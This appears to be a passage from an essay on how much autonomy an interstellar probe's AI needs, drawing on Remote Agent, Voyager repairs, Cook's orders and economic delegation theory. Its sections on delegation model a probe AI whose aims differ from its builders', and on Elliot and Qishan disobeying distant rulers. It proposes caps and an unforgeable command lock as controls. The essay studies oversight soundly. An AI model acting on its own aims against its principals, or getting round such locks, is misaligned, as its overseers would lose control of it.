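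The team wrote a correction and, overnight, designed and tested a new six-hour run to cover what the first run had missed. The project's managers accepted the new run but refused the correction because nobody had tested it enough. They preferred to risk a known bug, which would probably not recur in six hours, than to use new code that might contain an unknown one. The Remote Agent team had made the same choice for months, turning down 18 of 66 requested changes, including six of the last ten, because every change meant more testing.

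The second run, on 21 May, included more planning, engine operation and three simulated failures. There was also a real failure when some supporting software did not confirm that the engine had changed state, and Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up. Remote Agent's record of the craft no longer matched the craft's actual state, but this did no harm, and Remote Agent finished the other tasks. The first run had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, and the second met the rest.

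Remote Agent responded well to the simulated faults that its builders had described to it. The two real faults were in software, and Livingstone repaired neither. Its model covered switches and valves but not the executive's own code. People found the deadlock in less than a day through ordinary skilled debugging.

But a spacecraft can sometimes recover from a fault without diagnosing it. Engineers often fit a watchdog timer, which restarts a program that has stopped making progress. A restart would probably have got Remote Agent going again, since the order of events that triggered the bug was so rare. It would not have helped if the bug had occurred every time.

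### A general model plans a drive on Mars

On 8 December 2025 Perseverance drove 210 metres along a route planned by Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. Two days later it drove another 246 metres in the same way. JPL's human planners normally study pictures of the ground and choose points for the rover to drive through. Claude did this work on Earth, using pictures and slope data from orbit, and engineers checked the plan in a simulator before sending it. On Mars the rover followed the route with its own navigation software, which looks for obstacles and steers around them.

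The two drives are good evidence that a general model can do a job that used to take trained people, but weak evidence that a distant craft needs such a model on board. Claude had no deadline that people on Earth couldn't meet, and engineers could review its work. The rover had to avoid rocks in real time, too far away for anyone on Earth to steer it, and a much narrower program was enough for that.

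Perseverance has also gained abilities one narrow task at a time. In February 2026 it began working out its exact position by matching panoramas from its cameras with maps made from orbit. People on Earth had previously done the matching, so the rover might have to stop and wait for them when its position was uncertain. The new program removes that wait, but people still decide where the rover should go and why.

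### What the Voyagers could and couldn't fix

Engineers can define driving and landing tasks in advance. Faults are harder to define, and the Voyagers have been exposed to them for 49 years. The table below leaves out the longest repair, in 2023–24, and the outage that began in November 2026. Matsumoto records the faults of 1991, 1998 and 2010. The others come from JPL's *Interruption of Voyager 2 Telemetry Signal* (which is about Voyager 1, despite its title), JPL's *Engineers Solve Data Glitch on NASA's Voyager 1*, and reports by NASA and NASA JPL.

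| When | Craft | Fault | What fixed rules did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Voyager 1 | Radio signal arrived with no data in it | Did not restore the data | Sent a reset, and had data again within two days |
| 1991 | Voyager 1 | The oscillator that steadies the radio frequency failed | Switched to a backup, with no lasting effect | No rescue needed |
| 1998 | Voyager 2 | A faulty decoder switched off part of the radio | Did not restore contact | Sent a command to switch it on again after 2.5 days of silence |
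| 2010 | Voyager 2 | One bit of memory flipped in the data computer | Did not restore the data | Took a month to recover science data, and 4.5 more to realign two clocks |
| 2022 | Voyager 1 | Pointing data went through the wrong computer and came out garbled | Did not correct the route | Worked out the route and ordered the right one |
| Late 2024 | Voyager 1 | Data stopped after an automatic switch to a weaker transmitter | Made the switch | Reversed it |
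| October 2026 | Voyager 1 | A group of thrusters went offline and the signal disappeared | Switched to the backup thrusters | Were still planning their response when the signal returned |

Fixed rules worked best when a part had failed and a spare was available. By 2016 both craft were pointing themselves entirely with backup thrusters, and fault protection had made some of those swaps automatically. The rules did worse when a part kept running but did the wrong thing. In 2024 they cut off the data from one craft by protecting it in a way that its radio link couldn't support.

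The October 2026 case was unusual because the craft recovered before anyone understood the fault. Antennas on Earth failed to find its signal on 18 and 19 October. The signal returned on the 20th, before engineers had sent any commands to deal with the loss. By the end of the month, they knew that the thrusters had switched over, but not why the signal had disappeared. Kareem Badaruddin, the mission manager, said it was the first time they had seen the craft do anything like it.

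In 2023 Voyager 1's data stopped again, as it had in 1989, but for a different reason. An automatic rule based on the 1989 reset, restarting the equipment that sends data whenever the data stops, would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

### The repair of 2023–24

On 14 November 2023 Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. It was still receiving commands and otherwise working normally, according to NASA (2024). Over the following months its automatic systems kept the antenna pointed at Earth, which any repair required, but they did nothing to restore the data.

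The Voyager team had shrunk to about a dozen people, many of them part-time, and had no flight-software engineers. According to Roeder's *Termination Shock* (2024), managers recruited specialists from all over JPL. At least two came out of retirement, including one who had joined the project before launch. The group spent much of its time in the archives, among old circuit diagrams and memos. The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, told Roeder that people can't write down everything they have learnt, and that some of what they leave out becomes important later.

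A radio signal was still arriving, so Voyager 1 had power and its antenna pointed the right way. That suggested a computer fault, most likely in the flight data computer, which packages readings for transmission. Engineers would normally have had this computer send a copy of its memory, then looked for the error. But Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem* explains that the fault kept it from sending readable data. Any command might also make things worse without the engineers being able to tell.

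The engineers first tried safe measures, such as switching between main and backup hardware, but none worked. They wanted to load a repaired program into the computer's backup memory, but that memory had failed in 1981.

In February 2024 Voyager engineers decided to try each of the ten data formats on Voyager 1's computer, in case one avoided the damage. A similar method had fixed Voyager 2 in 2010. This time the code that normally changes the format was broken, so they would have to bypass the software and write directly into the memory. Engineers had avoided doing that since launch, and old memos show how much they feared it.

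The team sent the commands on Friday 1 March. On Sunday an engineer watching the incoming signal reported no change. Signal specialists then went through the raw radio recordings and found that one of the formats had produced unusual data. The data had none of the markers that normally show where a message begins, but one specialist noticed that the value 333B kept appearing.

That value came from the dead backup memory. Before giving up on it, engineers had filled every location with 3333, and a stuck bit in each one turned the last 3 into a B. The specialists could tell from the pattern that the computer was sending out the contents of its memory, which was what they needed.

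They compared the contents with a copy saved before the fault and found that 256 words (units of 16 bits) were corrupt, about 3% of the memory. One failed chip was the cause. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* identifies it as a type that stores 256 single bits, so it held only one bit of each word. But a computer can't use an instruction with a bit missing.

Nobody could replace the chip, and no free stretch of memory was long enough to hold the lost code. Two engineers, aged 70 and 28, split the code into pieces that fit the available gaps, made the pieces work together, and corrected every reference to the old addresses. They did this manually, using hand-drawn circuit diagrams. The programming tools, test hardware and simulators for that computer no longer existed, so they could check the new code only by reading it.

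On 18 April the team sent the code that packages engineering data. Two days later it received the first readings of the craft's health in five months. It then moved the remaining code the same way to restore the science data.

The managers of Deep Space 1 had refused a correction after a night of testing, whereas the Voyager team sent one that it couldn't test at all. Both decisions were sensible, because Deep Space 1 could finish its experiment without the correction, while Voyager 1 was of little use without data. A machine that repairs its own probe would also have to judge when an untested repair is worth the risk.

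### Could a machine on board have done it?

This repair is the strongest evidence in the spacecraft record for step 4 of the argument from delay to general intelligence. Nobody had written a procedure for the fault. To fix it, people drew on radio engineering, memory hardware and 1970s programming, read the reasoning of colleagues long gone, and weighed the risk of each command. Probably none of them could have done it alone. A machine replacing them would have needed a good engineering team's abilities across several fields, which is close to general intelligence.

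The repair is not evidence for step 5, the need for superhuman judgment, because humans made it. The same is true of every other fault that ground control has fixed, however brilliant the solution.

The evidence for step 4 should also count for less, because much of the difficulty came from working at a distance. The engineers needed more than three months to get a copy of the memory and several more weeks to find the damage in it. A program with direct access to the memory could compare it with a stored copy in a moment, without any insight. Matsumoto also notes that faults tend to occur when nobody is monitoring the craft, and that newer data may have overwritten the traces by the time engineers look. An onboard program could save the traces before that happens.

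Software can also move code to avoid bad memory, given the right tools. If engineers had foreseen a dead chip, they could have left the whole repair to fixed rules. Bounded autonomy would therefore be enough for foreseen faults, and designers of a new probe have a long list of past faults to work from. But Voyager 1 had survived 46 years of faults, and its software still didn't cover this one. On a voyage of a century or more, a probe is likely to have another fault that isn't on the list.

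Engineers sent commands to Voyager 1 about once a week, so there was time for around twenty exchanges before the first readable data arrived. With hindsight, two would have been enough, one to get a copy of the probe's memory and one to send the first part of the new code. At the distance of Proxima, those two exchanges would take 17 years. In 2016 Voyager 1 had about 52 watts more than it needed to run without its instruments and was losing 4 watts a year, so that margin would have lasted only 13 years.

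A capable repair program would shorten the wait, but it would have to run on chips that can also fail. On Voyager 1, the fault was in one of three computers, and the other two kept working. If a probe had only one computer, a dead chip might disable the program meant to find the fault. The Remote Agent deadlock was a small example, since the part that stopped was the one in control. A probe that repairs itself therefore needs a second, independent computer, preferably a simple one, to restart or replace the first.

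Intelligence can also do little about some faults. Voyager 1's propellant lines are partly clogged, and engineers have found no way to clear them. Instead, they let the antenna drift slightly further before correcting it, so that the thrusters fire less often. That was a good decision, but it only delays the problem. According to Foust, Joe Westlake, who directs the NASA division that operates the Voyagers, worries more about a crumbling diaphragm in a fuel tank than about the shortage of power. The diaphragm could disable the thrusters, and the craft could then no longer point at Earth. A more intelligent computer on board might delay that, but it couldn't make new thrusters without materials and tools.

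### The outage at one light-day

On 14 November 2026, an antenna in Australia received a signal from Voyager 1 that contained no data. Engineers could still use the signal and the craft's calculated path to confirm that it passed one light-day from Earth on 18 November, as Jspace News reports in *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). They didn't need onboard data because Voyager 1 cannot change its speed.

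The empty signal also shows that the transmitter works and that the pointing computer, which follows fixed rules, is still keeping the antenna aimed at Earth. People are diagnosing the fault, and they have a better start than in 2023 because they know what a failed memory chip did then and how they worked around it. They are also checking whether the fault is linked to the loss of signal in October.

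On 27 November, NASA said it was still trying to diagnose the cause. *Scientists Holding Their Breath* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a NASA spokesperson told the Boston Globe, in an article of 3 December, that finding the cause "may take weeks or longer". In the 19 days to 3 December, the team had time for at most nine exchanges with the craft.

If the engineers succeed, the outage will be another case of expert repair. If they fail, that would be evidence of a need for superhuman judgment only if a better engineer could have prevented the failure with the same signal, commands and ageing hardware. The craft may instead have lost a part that nothing can replace, or the empty signal may contain too little information for anyone to find the fault.

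## Can people at home decide in advance or during the flight?

Engineers repaired Voyager 1 after its faults had happened, but people can also make decisions for a probe before it needs them. The signal delay only prevents them from using information that the probe is the first to collect. Choosing a landing site, for example, requires knowing what the mission is for, how much risk its owners accept, how landing legs behave on gravel and what the ground is like. People at home can work out all of this in advance except what the ground is like, and telescopes may show them a little of that.

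### How late can an update leave?

A probe flying to a star 10 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light arrives 100 years after launch, as measured on Earth. A message sent from Earth in year 90 takes ten years to get there, so it arrives with the probe. People at home therefore have 90 years after launch to learn more and change their minds.

The last message can also draw on the probe's own reports up to about year 82. By then the probe has covered 8.2 light-years, so a report takes 8.2 years to come back and arrives in year 90, just in time. For a star d light-years away and a probe that flies at a fraction v of the speed of light, the last useful report leaves the probe in year

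(d/v) · (1 − v) / (1 + v)

| Journey | Probe arrives | Last update leaves Earth | Latest probe report it can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima at 20% of light speed | year 21 | year 17 | year 14 |
| 10 light-years at 10% | year 100 | year 90 | year 82 |
| 10 light-years at 1% | year 1,000 | year 990 | year 980 |
| 1,000 light-years at 10% | year 10,000 | year 9,000 | year 8,182 |

The gap between the last useful report and the arrival is always a little shorter than the round-trip delay at the target. For a slow probe it is a tiny part of the journey. (Whether anyone would still be sending updates after 9,000 years is another matter.)

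People's knowledge of the target is slightly older than their knowledge of the probe. Light that leaves the star in year 80 passes the probe in year 82 and reaches Earth in year 90. Whether people see that light through telescopes or read about it in the probe's report, they learn about the star as it was 20 years before the arrival. The weather on its planets will have changed by the time the probe arrives, though their masses and orbits will be nearly the same.

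For most of the flight, people at home can also see the target better than the probe can. In year 82 the probe is 5.5 times closer to the star than Earth is, so a one-metre telescope on board shows about as much detail as a 5.5-metre telescope at home, and astronomers already have larger ones. A year before arrival the same small telescope matches one 100 metres wide. Nearly everything that only the probe can discover therefore comes in the last few years of the flight and after it, too late for any update to take it into account before the probe arrives. (After arrival, the probe can still ask and wait if the decision has no early deadline.)

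Engineers would not want to leave a big change until year 90, because a faulty update could end the mission and they would have no time to correct it. An update sent from Earth in year 73 reaches the probe in year 81. The probe's report on the update reaches Earth in year 89, leaving a year to send a correction. After year 73, it would be wiser to send only small changes, such as a more accurate estimate of a planet's orbit, and to keep the old software on board in case the new version fails.

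### Sending a new AI to an old probe

Hein and Baxter suggest that an update could be a whole AI, transmitted to the target system if AI at home has improved quickly since the launch. They point out that engineers already update software on spacecraft in flight. In their most ambitious version, the AI would arrive by radio or laser, study the system, and then travel on as a signal to Earth or to a probe at another star, learning as it went. They also imagine sending a newer AI to an Ambassador, their probe for contact with another civilisation, if the encounter lasted for decades.

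So even if signal delay means that a probe needs general intelligence at its target, its builders don't need to have invented it by the launch date. In the example above, they would have another 90 years. Nobody at home knows what is on the ground, but a new AI, unlike a new plan, improves the probe's judgment of whatever it finds there.

The probe would still need suitable equipment at launch. A trillion bytes of software would take about 250 years to arrive at 1,000 bits a second, but only three months at a million bits a second. The computer would also have to be large enough from the start, because only software can be sent by radio. In Hein and Baxter's design, the main computer runs on starlight and stays off between the stars, so a new AI would run on it for the first time at the target. Engineers could test the software beforehand on an identical computer at home, but that computer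 would not have spent a century exposed to cosmic radiation.

### How to write orders for an unknown place

The British Admiralty had a similar problem in 1768, when it sent Lieutenant James Cook to the Pacific in the *Endeavour*. Cook was to watch Venus cross the Sun from Tahiti, then open sealed orders to look for a great southern continent that many geographers believed in. No letter from London could reach him during the search, so the Admiralty had to put all its instructions for the search in the packet. The orders, reproduced in the National Library of Australia's *James Cook's secret instructions*, combine four kinds of instruction that would also suit a probe.

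| Kind of instruction | Cook's orders | A possible version for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Branching plan | Sail south to latitude 40°. If no continent appears, search westward between 40° and 35° as far as New Zealand | If the planet has air, use it to slow down. If not, use the engine |
| General rule | While exploring New Zealand, keep enough provisions to reach a known port | Keep enough fuel to climb to a higher orbit |
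| Ranked goals with limits | Chart any new islands, but don't let them distract from the continent. Take possession of places on the continent only with the inhabitants' consent, unless nobody lives there | Study the moons, but not at the expense of the main planet. Never land where there may be life |
| Fallback | In an emergency that nobody foresaw, consult the officers and do what seems best for the service | Go into safe mode and call home |

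Safe mode needs hardly any intelligence, but the Admiralty's fallback was human judgment, which worked only because there were capable people on the ship. If a probe has to do whatever seems best in any situation, it needs something like general intelligence, so its builders have good reason to leave as few cases as possible to the fallback.

People at home can't decide everything in advance by listing every case. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts are unknown at launch, such as whether the planet has air, whether its surface is solid and whether the main radio will still work. Two such facts give four cases, three give eight, and twenty give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An engineer who spent one hour on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 524 years to finish. Ten more unknown facts would raise the number of cases to over a billion.

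Rules shorten the list because most facts make no difference to most decisions. "If there is no air, don't use the parachute" covers half of the million cases, whatever the other nineteen facts are. If the right response to each fact doesn't depend on the others, twenty rules with two branches each are enough, for a total of 40 lines. If the response depends on pairs of facts, there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, for a total of 760 lines. Groups of three would take 9,120 lines. The full million is necessary only if every fact can change the right response to all the others.

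Giving the probe goals can make its instructions even shorter, because the probe works out for itself how to respond to the one case it meets. Remote Agent ran Deep Space 1 this way, from a mission plan with only two goals. This approach requires a planning program and a reasonably accurate model of the probe and its surroundings.

A short instruction can also be hard to follow. To obey "Don't land on soft ground", the probe has to recognise soft ground from above. A narrow program can learn to do that if engineers have enough examples to train it on, but they may have none if the ground is unlike any in the Solar System. The case for general intelligence then depends on how hard it is to recognise the situation, since people have already decided what the probe should do.

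### What can still go wrong

The twenty facts above answer questions that somebody thought to ask. If nobody thought of a question, the plan has no branch for its answer, and the probe may not even reach its fallback, because an unforeseen situation can resemble a foreseen one closely enough to set off the wrong rule. Actions can also have unforeseen side effects. Hein and Baxter give the example of a probe that builds itself a larger telescope. The telescope shifts the probe's centre of mass, so the probe uses more fuel and doesn't last as long.

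Sensible rules can also conflict. A probe that must send its data home and keep its fuel lines warm can't do both if it has power for only one. Ranking the goals settles this kind of conflict, but a strict ranking can have absurd results. Suppose "never contaminate a living world" always comes before "study the surface". No observation from orbit can prove that a planet is lifeless, so the probe would never land, even if the chance of life were one in a billion. People have to set the highest chance of life at which the probe may still land, which they can do at home. The probe must then estimate the chance on the spot, which may be the hardest part of the decision.

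The fallback can also do harm, because a spacecraft that does nothing keeps moving. A probe that enters safe mode while braking may fly out of the target system, and one that enters it while landing will crash. Even a probe left in orbit can be a problem if its orbit slowly decays and it hits a world that might have life. NASA sent Galileo into Jupiter in 2003, while it could still steer the craft, to keep it from one day hitting the moon Europa.

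Designers can reduce this danger by giving each stage of the mission its own fallback. During the cruise, the probe could keep its antenna pointed at Earth. During braking, it could restart the engine using a spare computer or, if that failed, carry out a stored set of observations as it flew past. A lander could climb back to orbit unless it was already too low, in which case it would have to continue its descent. An orbiter could move to a safer orbit before its fuel ran low. These fallbacks require careful engineering, but only bounded autonomy.

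### How much freedom is best?

Economists study a simple version of this problem, called delegation. A principal wants something done, and an agent knows more about the situation but has slightly different aims. The principal can't pay or punish the agent and can only decide which actions to permit. Giving the agent more freedom lets it make better use of what it knows, but also lets it pursue its own aims further. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the problem to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 thesis.

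Suppose a probe must decide how much radiation to accept on a close pass of a planet. The right dose, θ, depends on what the probe finds when it arrives. On a scale where 0 is the lowest dose that could be right and 1 the highest, people at home consider every value of θ equally likely. If the probe accepts a dose a, the loss to the mission is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The probe knows θ, but because its builders trained it to value data, it prefers a dose that is higher than θ by a fixed amount b.

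If people at home fix the dose in advance, their best choice is the middle of the range, 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If they give the probe complete freedom, it always chooses θ + b, and the loss is b², or 0.04 when b = 0.2. Complete freedom is better than a fixed order in this case, even though the probe always takes too much risk.

But a cap is better than either. Let the probe choose any dose up to a limit c. It takes the dose it prefers whenever that is below c, and otherwise it takes c. The average loss is

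L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The first term comes from the cases in which the cap makes no difference, and the other two come from the cases in which it does. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at the best cap, c = 1 − b. The loss is then b² − 4b³/3. With b = 0.2, the probe may choose any dose up to 0.8, and the average loss falls to 0.029.

A simple average also shows, without calculus, why 0.8 is the right cap. The cap limits the probe's dose whenever θ is above 0.6. In those cases the right dose is between 0.6 and 1 and averages 0.8, so the cap is the best fixed order for them. The probe chooses its own dose in all other cases.

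| Difference in aims, b | Loss with a fixed order | Loss with full freedom | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Share of cases the probe decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | none |

When b is 0.3, full freedom is worse than a fixed order, but freedom under a cap is still clearly better than both. People at home should make the whole decision themselves only when b reaches 0.5.

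In this example, no more complicated list of permitted doses does better. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a test for this by the economists Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek. For each value of θ, the test subtracts the average right dose for all values up to θ from the dose the agent prefers, then multiplies the result by the chance that the true value is no higher than θ. Here that gives θ²/2 + bθ. Because the graph of this function always curves upwards, the best permission is a single unbroken range or one fixed action. With other patterns of disagreement, the best permission can be two separate ranges with a forbidden middle. For a probe, that might mean permission to pass far away or very close, but nowhere in between. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions for this case.

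### What the delegation model leaves out

For a probe, the model's biggest omission is that its agent never makes a mistake about θ. Suppose the probe misjudges the right dose by a random error of typical size s. The loss with full freedom then becomes b² + s². With b = 0.2, the probe still does better than a fixed order as long as s is below about 0.21, a fifth of the range of possible answers. The probe can therefore do better than orders written before launch with fairly poor judgment, nowhere near superhuman. More intelligence would reduce s but not b, because b is a difference in aims.

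People at home also have to know how likely each value of θ is, and for an unexplored planet they don't. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) studies what they should do without that knowledge. In its basic case, the best rule permits one fixed default action and a separate range of free choice whose limits the principal draws at random. *Random Cap* (2026) also arrives at a randomly drawn cap for a closely related problem. Randomness helps because any single cap is badly wrong in some possible world, while a mixture of caps is never as bad as the worst of them. The default action with a range of discretion closely resembles what spacecraft engineers already use, a safe mode alongside a set of permitted actions.

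The best limit also depends on the shape of the losses. *Random Cap* uses squared losses mainly because they keep the mathematics manageable, and treats the assumption that b is constant as more restrictive. Real disagreement may grow or shrink with the situation, and then a limit at both ends may be better than a cap. Squared losses also rise smoothly, whereas a slightly larger dose of radiation might destroy the computer. If so, people at home should set the cap lower than the formula suggests.

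A real probe also makes more than one decision, which can make delegation easier. If b is 0.5 or more, separate caps leave the probe no freedom, but *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that with two such decisions, the principal should limit only the total. Suppose the probe passes two planets and may divide a total dose of 1 between them. It is biased towards more radiation at both, but it has no reason to favour the wrong planet, so it divides the dose sensibly. The expected loss over the two passes is 0.083, compared with 0.167 for two fixed orders. Budgets for fuel, power or risk may therefore be among the most useful instructions people can send with a probe.

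Finding the best set of permitted actions can be very hard when there are many kinds of action and situation, and *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* cites work from 2018 which proves that the problem is computationally hard in general. That work also shows that a simple threshold gives the principal at least half of what the best possible rule would, if the agent's bias meets a certain condition. Mission planners might reasonably settle for a simple limit whose effects they understand.

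### Cook chooses a way home

By the end of March 1770 Cook had sailed around New Zealand and found no continent there. His orders, which the Admiralty had signed twenty months earlier, let him choose whether to return by Cape Horn or the Cape of Good Hope. *Range from Cape Turnagain to Western Entrance of Cook's Streight*, a chapter of the official account of 1773, describes how he decided.

Cook consulted his officers. He wanted to go by Cape Horn, because that route would show whether the southern continent existed. But they would have had to sail far south in the middle of winter, in a ship they didn't think was fit for it. Going straight to the Cape of Good Hope had the same drawback and offered no discoveries. They decided instead to sail west to New Holland, now Australia, follow its unexplored east coast northwards, and go home through the East Indies. If that proved impossible, they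 would look for some islands that the navigator Quirós had reported.

A short rule would have led to the same choice: reject any route the ship might not survive, then take the one most likely to lead to discoveries. The difficult part was judging what the ship could survive, which nobody in London could have done in 1768. This is a good example of orders that leave open only what people must learn on the spot.

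The navigation went very well. J. C. Beaglehole writes in *The Life of Captain James Cook* that Cook charted two thousand miles of coast in four months. At one point he had to anchor in sixteen feet of water, in a ship that needed fourteen, while the master went ahead in a boat to measure the depth. Orders from London could not have helped him there.

The part of Cook's orders about the inhabitants went badly. The Admiralty required him to get the inhabitants' consent before taking possession of places on the southern continent. A separate clause told him to take possession of newly discovered islands and did not mention consent, the National Library of Australia notes. The east coast of New Holland was neither the continent he was looking for nor a new island, so neither clause clearly applied. Cook also carried advice from Lord Morton, the president of the Royal Society, who urged the crew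 to do no harm and to respect Indigenous people's occupation of their land, according to the National Library of Australia's *Hints offered to the consideration of Captain Cook*.

On 22 August 1770 Cook claimed the whole coast from latitude 38° south to its northern tip for the King. In his journal, transcribed in the National Museum of Australia's *August 1770*, he records smoke on every part of the coast he had recently passed. He also records people on the island where he raised the flag, who withdrew as he approached. He doesn't mention their consent, and he justifies the claim by saying that no European had seen the coast before.

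Cook was highly intelligent, so a lack of ability doesn't explain this choice. Where his instructions were unclear, he followed the reading that served the people who had sent him. Britain later decided to found a colony at Botany Bay based on his reports, and the people who already lived on that coast suffered as a result. The delegation model would leave out their losses entirely, since it includes only the principal's. If builders want a probe to protect anyone or anything else, they must write that into its orders and make clear where it applies.

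### Captain Elliot and the island of Hong Kong

Captain Charles Elliot and his cousin George were Britain's negotiators in China during the First Opium War. In February 1840 the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, instructed them to obtain at least one island for trade, along with other terms. George went home ill that November, leaving Charles as the only negotiator. On 20 January 1841 Charles announced a preliminary agreement with the Chinese commissioner, Qishan. Britain would get Hong Kong, six million dollars and official dealings on equal terms, and would give back some captured forts and the island of Zhoushan.

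A steamer left with the news three days later. On 26 January, long before anyone in London could object, the British navy took formal possession of Hong Kong. By 13 April the news had reached Queen Victoria, who complained in a letter printed in *Old Hong Kong* that Elliot had "completely disobeyed" his instructions. Palmerston thought the terms far too weak and dismissed him on 21 April. The agreement had already collapsed in February, and fighting had resumed. In June, with news of his dismissal presumably still on its way, Elliot began selling plots of land on the island.

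Elliot met the only requirement about islands, which was to obtain at least one. But that requirement set only a minimum. It didn't specify how much money or how many other concessions an island was worth, and Elliot accepted a bargain that Palmerston would have refused. Elliot's choice later looked better than Palmerston had judged it, because the treaty that ended the war in 1842 also gave Britain Hong Kong, which Palmerston had dismissed as a barren island with hardly a house on it.

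Qishan was much closer to his capital and disobeyed more openly. The emperor's order to attack the British reached him on 9 February, after about two weeks. He kept negotiating, and on the 14th he wrote that the order had come only the day before. He knew more about the military position than the emperor did. In a report that month he warned that the forts were easy to blockade and that many of their guns were obsolete or out of order. The British captured the remaining forts before the end of February. The emperor had Qishan tried, and the court sentenced him to death but later released him.

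Qishan had received a clear order in time to follow it, so a faster message would not have made him obey. He disagreed with the emperor, and knowing more than the emperor probably made him more willing to act on that disagreement. Engineers can restrain a probe more firmly than an emperor could restrain an official, for example by giving its AI no way to fire the engine beyond a set limit. But if people at home want to change that limit during the flight, the probe needs a lock that opens only for messages from Earth that its AI cannot forge.

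## Does a probe that only flies past need more than a fixed programme?

A flyby probe has few tasks, because it can't stop, land or build anything, but it must do the most important ones extremely fast. At a fifth of the speed of light, it covers the distance from the Earth to the Sun in about 42 minutes and the width of the Earth in a fifth of a second.

*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (Eubanks, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed plan for such an encounter. A laser near Earth would push 1,000 thin discs, each four metres wide and weighing 3.6 grams, towards Proxima b, a rocky planet whose distance from its star could allow liquid water. The flight would take 21 years. The table combines the paper's figures with simple calculations from the probes' speed.

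| Time from closest approach | Distance from Proxima (Earth–Sun distances) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days before | 10,000 | The probes can detect Proxima b as a point of light |
| 8 days before | 271 | They can see the star as a disc and locate its flares |
| 15 hours before | 21 | They can see the planet as a disc |
| Closest approach | less than 0.1 | The close flyby lasts under a minute |
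| 17 minutes after | 0.4 | They finish turning to face Earth |
| 1 year after | 13,000 | They finish sending their data |
| 4.2 years after | 54,000 | The first data reach Earth |
| 10.6 years after | 134,000 | The first reply from Earth reaches the probes |

If the probes send a signal as they pass Proxima, Earth's reply reaches them 2 × 4.24 / (1 − 0.2) = 10.6 years later, when they are about two light-years beyond the star. The exchange would take 8.5 years if they stayed at Proxima, but they keep moving away at 20% of the speed of light.

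### What the probes must do for themselves

The probes must find the planet against the stars. To look ahead, a probe has to expose its cameras to the thin gas between the stars, which wears them away at the probe's speed. If a camera survives for three months, watching from 300 days before arrival will take four probes, one after another.

If the planet isn't where people at home predicted, the swarm can steer a little by tilting its discs against the gas. Eubanks and colleagues expect this to give a sideways speed of up to about one kilometre a second. At that speed, a probe would move 26 million kilometres in 300 days, more than the width of the planet's orbit. In the last 15 hours it would move only about 50,000 kilometres, so the probes have to start any large correction early.

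The probe also has to turn to the right angle before it reaches the planet. If it passed 10,000 kilometres away, the planet would sweep across its sky at more than 300 degrees a second, but the probe takes 17 minutes to turn through 180 degrees. It can't turn fast enough to follow the planet, so it has to let the planet cross its field of view.

An ordinary exposure of a hundredth of a second would smear the picture across 30,000 pixels. The plan is to take up to a million very short exposures a second, then align them and add them together, which is a demanding but geometric task.

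The probes can't coordinate with each other during the closest pass either. Light takes a third of a second to cross the swarm, and in that time each probe moves 20,000 kilometres. At the planned 10,000 bits a second, a probe would need 13 minutes to send a neighbour one uncompressed black-and-white picture of a million pixels.

The swarm would therefore adjust its schedule in the week before the encounter. If early pictures showed a planet covered in cloud, it could spend less time observing craters and more observing weather. This requires more than a fixed timetable, but conditional instructions written before launch would be enough.

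### Where will the planet be?

The laser pushes each probe for only about eight minutes, so people have to aim the probe 21 years before it arrives. The light they use to aim it left Proxima more than four years before that, so they must predict the planet's position 25.5 years ahead, or 831 orbits.

The swarm would be 100,000 kilometres wide. To place the planet within that distance, astronomers need to know the length of its orbit to about three parts in a million. The value that Eubanks and colleagues list is 11.187 days, with an uncertainty of 0.003 days, which is about a hundred times too large. After 831 orbits, the planet could be a fifth of an orbit, or 10 million kilometres, from its predicted place. (They give a far larger error of 7.6 orbits, apparently because they calculated it from the uncertainty in the orbit's size and not from the period.)

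The distance to the star is also uncertain by about 17 times the Earth-Sun distance. That makes the arrival time uncertain by 12 hours, during which the planet moves two million kilometres. Astronomers don't yet know the tilt of the planet's orbit either.

Better telescopes could remove much of this error before launch. Updates could help during the flight, although Eubanks, Blase and colleagues (2023), in *Swarming Proxima Centauri*, point out that the newest one would be at least 8.5 years old at the flyby. Under the 2026 plan, a small expedition could also go a year or more ahead and pass its measurements straight to the main swarm. All of these remedies supply better measurements, without which even a more intelligent computer could not locate the planet.

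### Many probes instead of a clever one

In the 2023 proposal, a laser would launch hundreds or thousands of probes one at a time, each slightly faster than the last, so that the later ones catch up and form a swarm. Each probe that catches up would then turn its flat side to the gas to slow to its neighbours' speed. In the 2026 version, the launches take six days and the swarm gathers within about 2.8 years.

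People on Earth can track the probes and send each one its position for the first month or so. After that, the probes find each other with infrared lasers. Each probe measures the distance to its neighbours and, if the distance is wrong, corrects it by changing its angle to the gas. Both papers call this a "hive mind", but it is much simpler than the phrase suggests.

All the probes send the same message home by laser, timing their pulses to reach Earth together. Eubanks and colleagues assume that 300 of the 1,000 probes survive, with 270 in the main swarm and the rest aimed at two other planets, one of which may not exist. The 270 lasers have a combined average power of about a tenth of a watt. A square kilometre of receivers on Earth would collect around three photons from each pulse, enough for about 900 bits a second.

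Large numbers make accurate aim less important. If the planet is somewhere near the middle of the swarm, a probe at a random place in the swarm has about a one in ten chance of passing within 10,000 kilometres of the surface without hitting it. Of 270 probes, about 27 would pass that close. Even if only 30 were left, the chance that at least one did so would be about 96%, and no probe would need to determine which one it would be.

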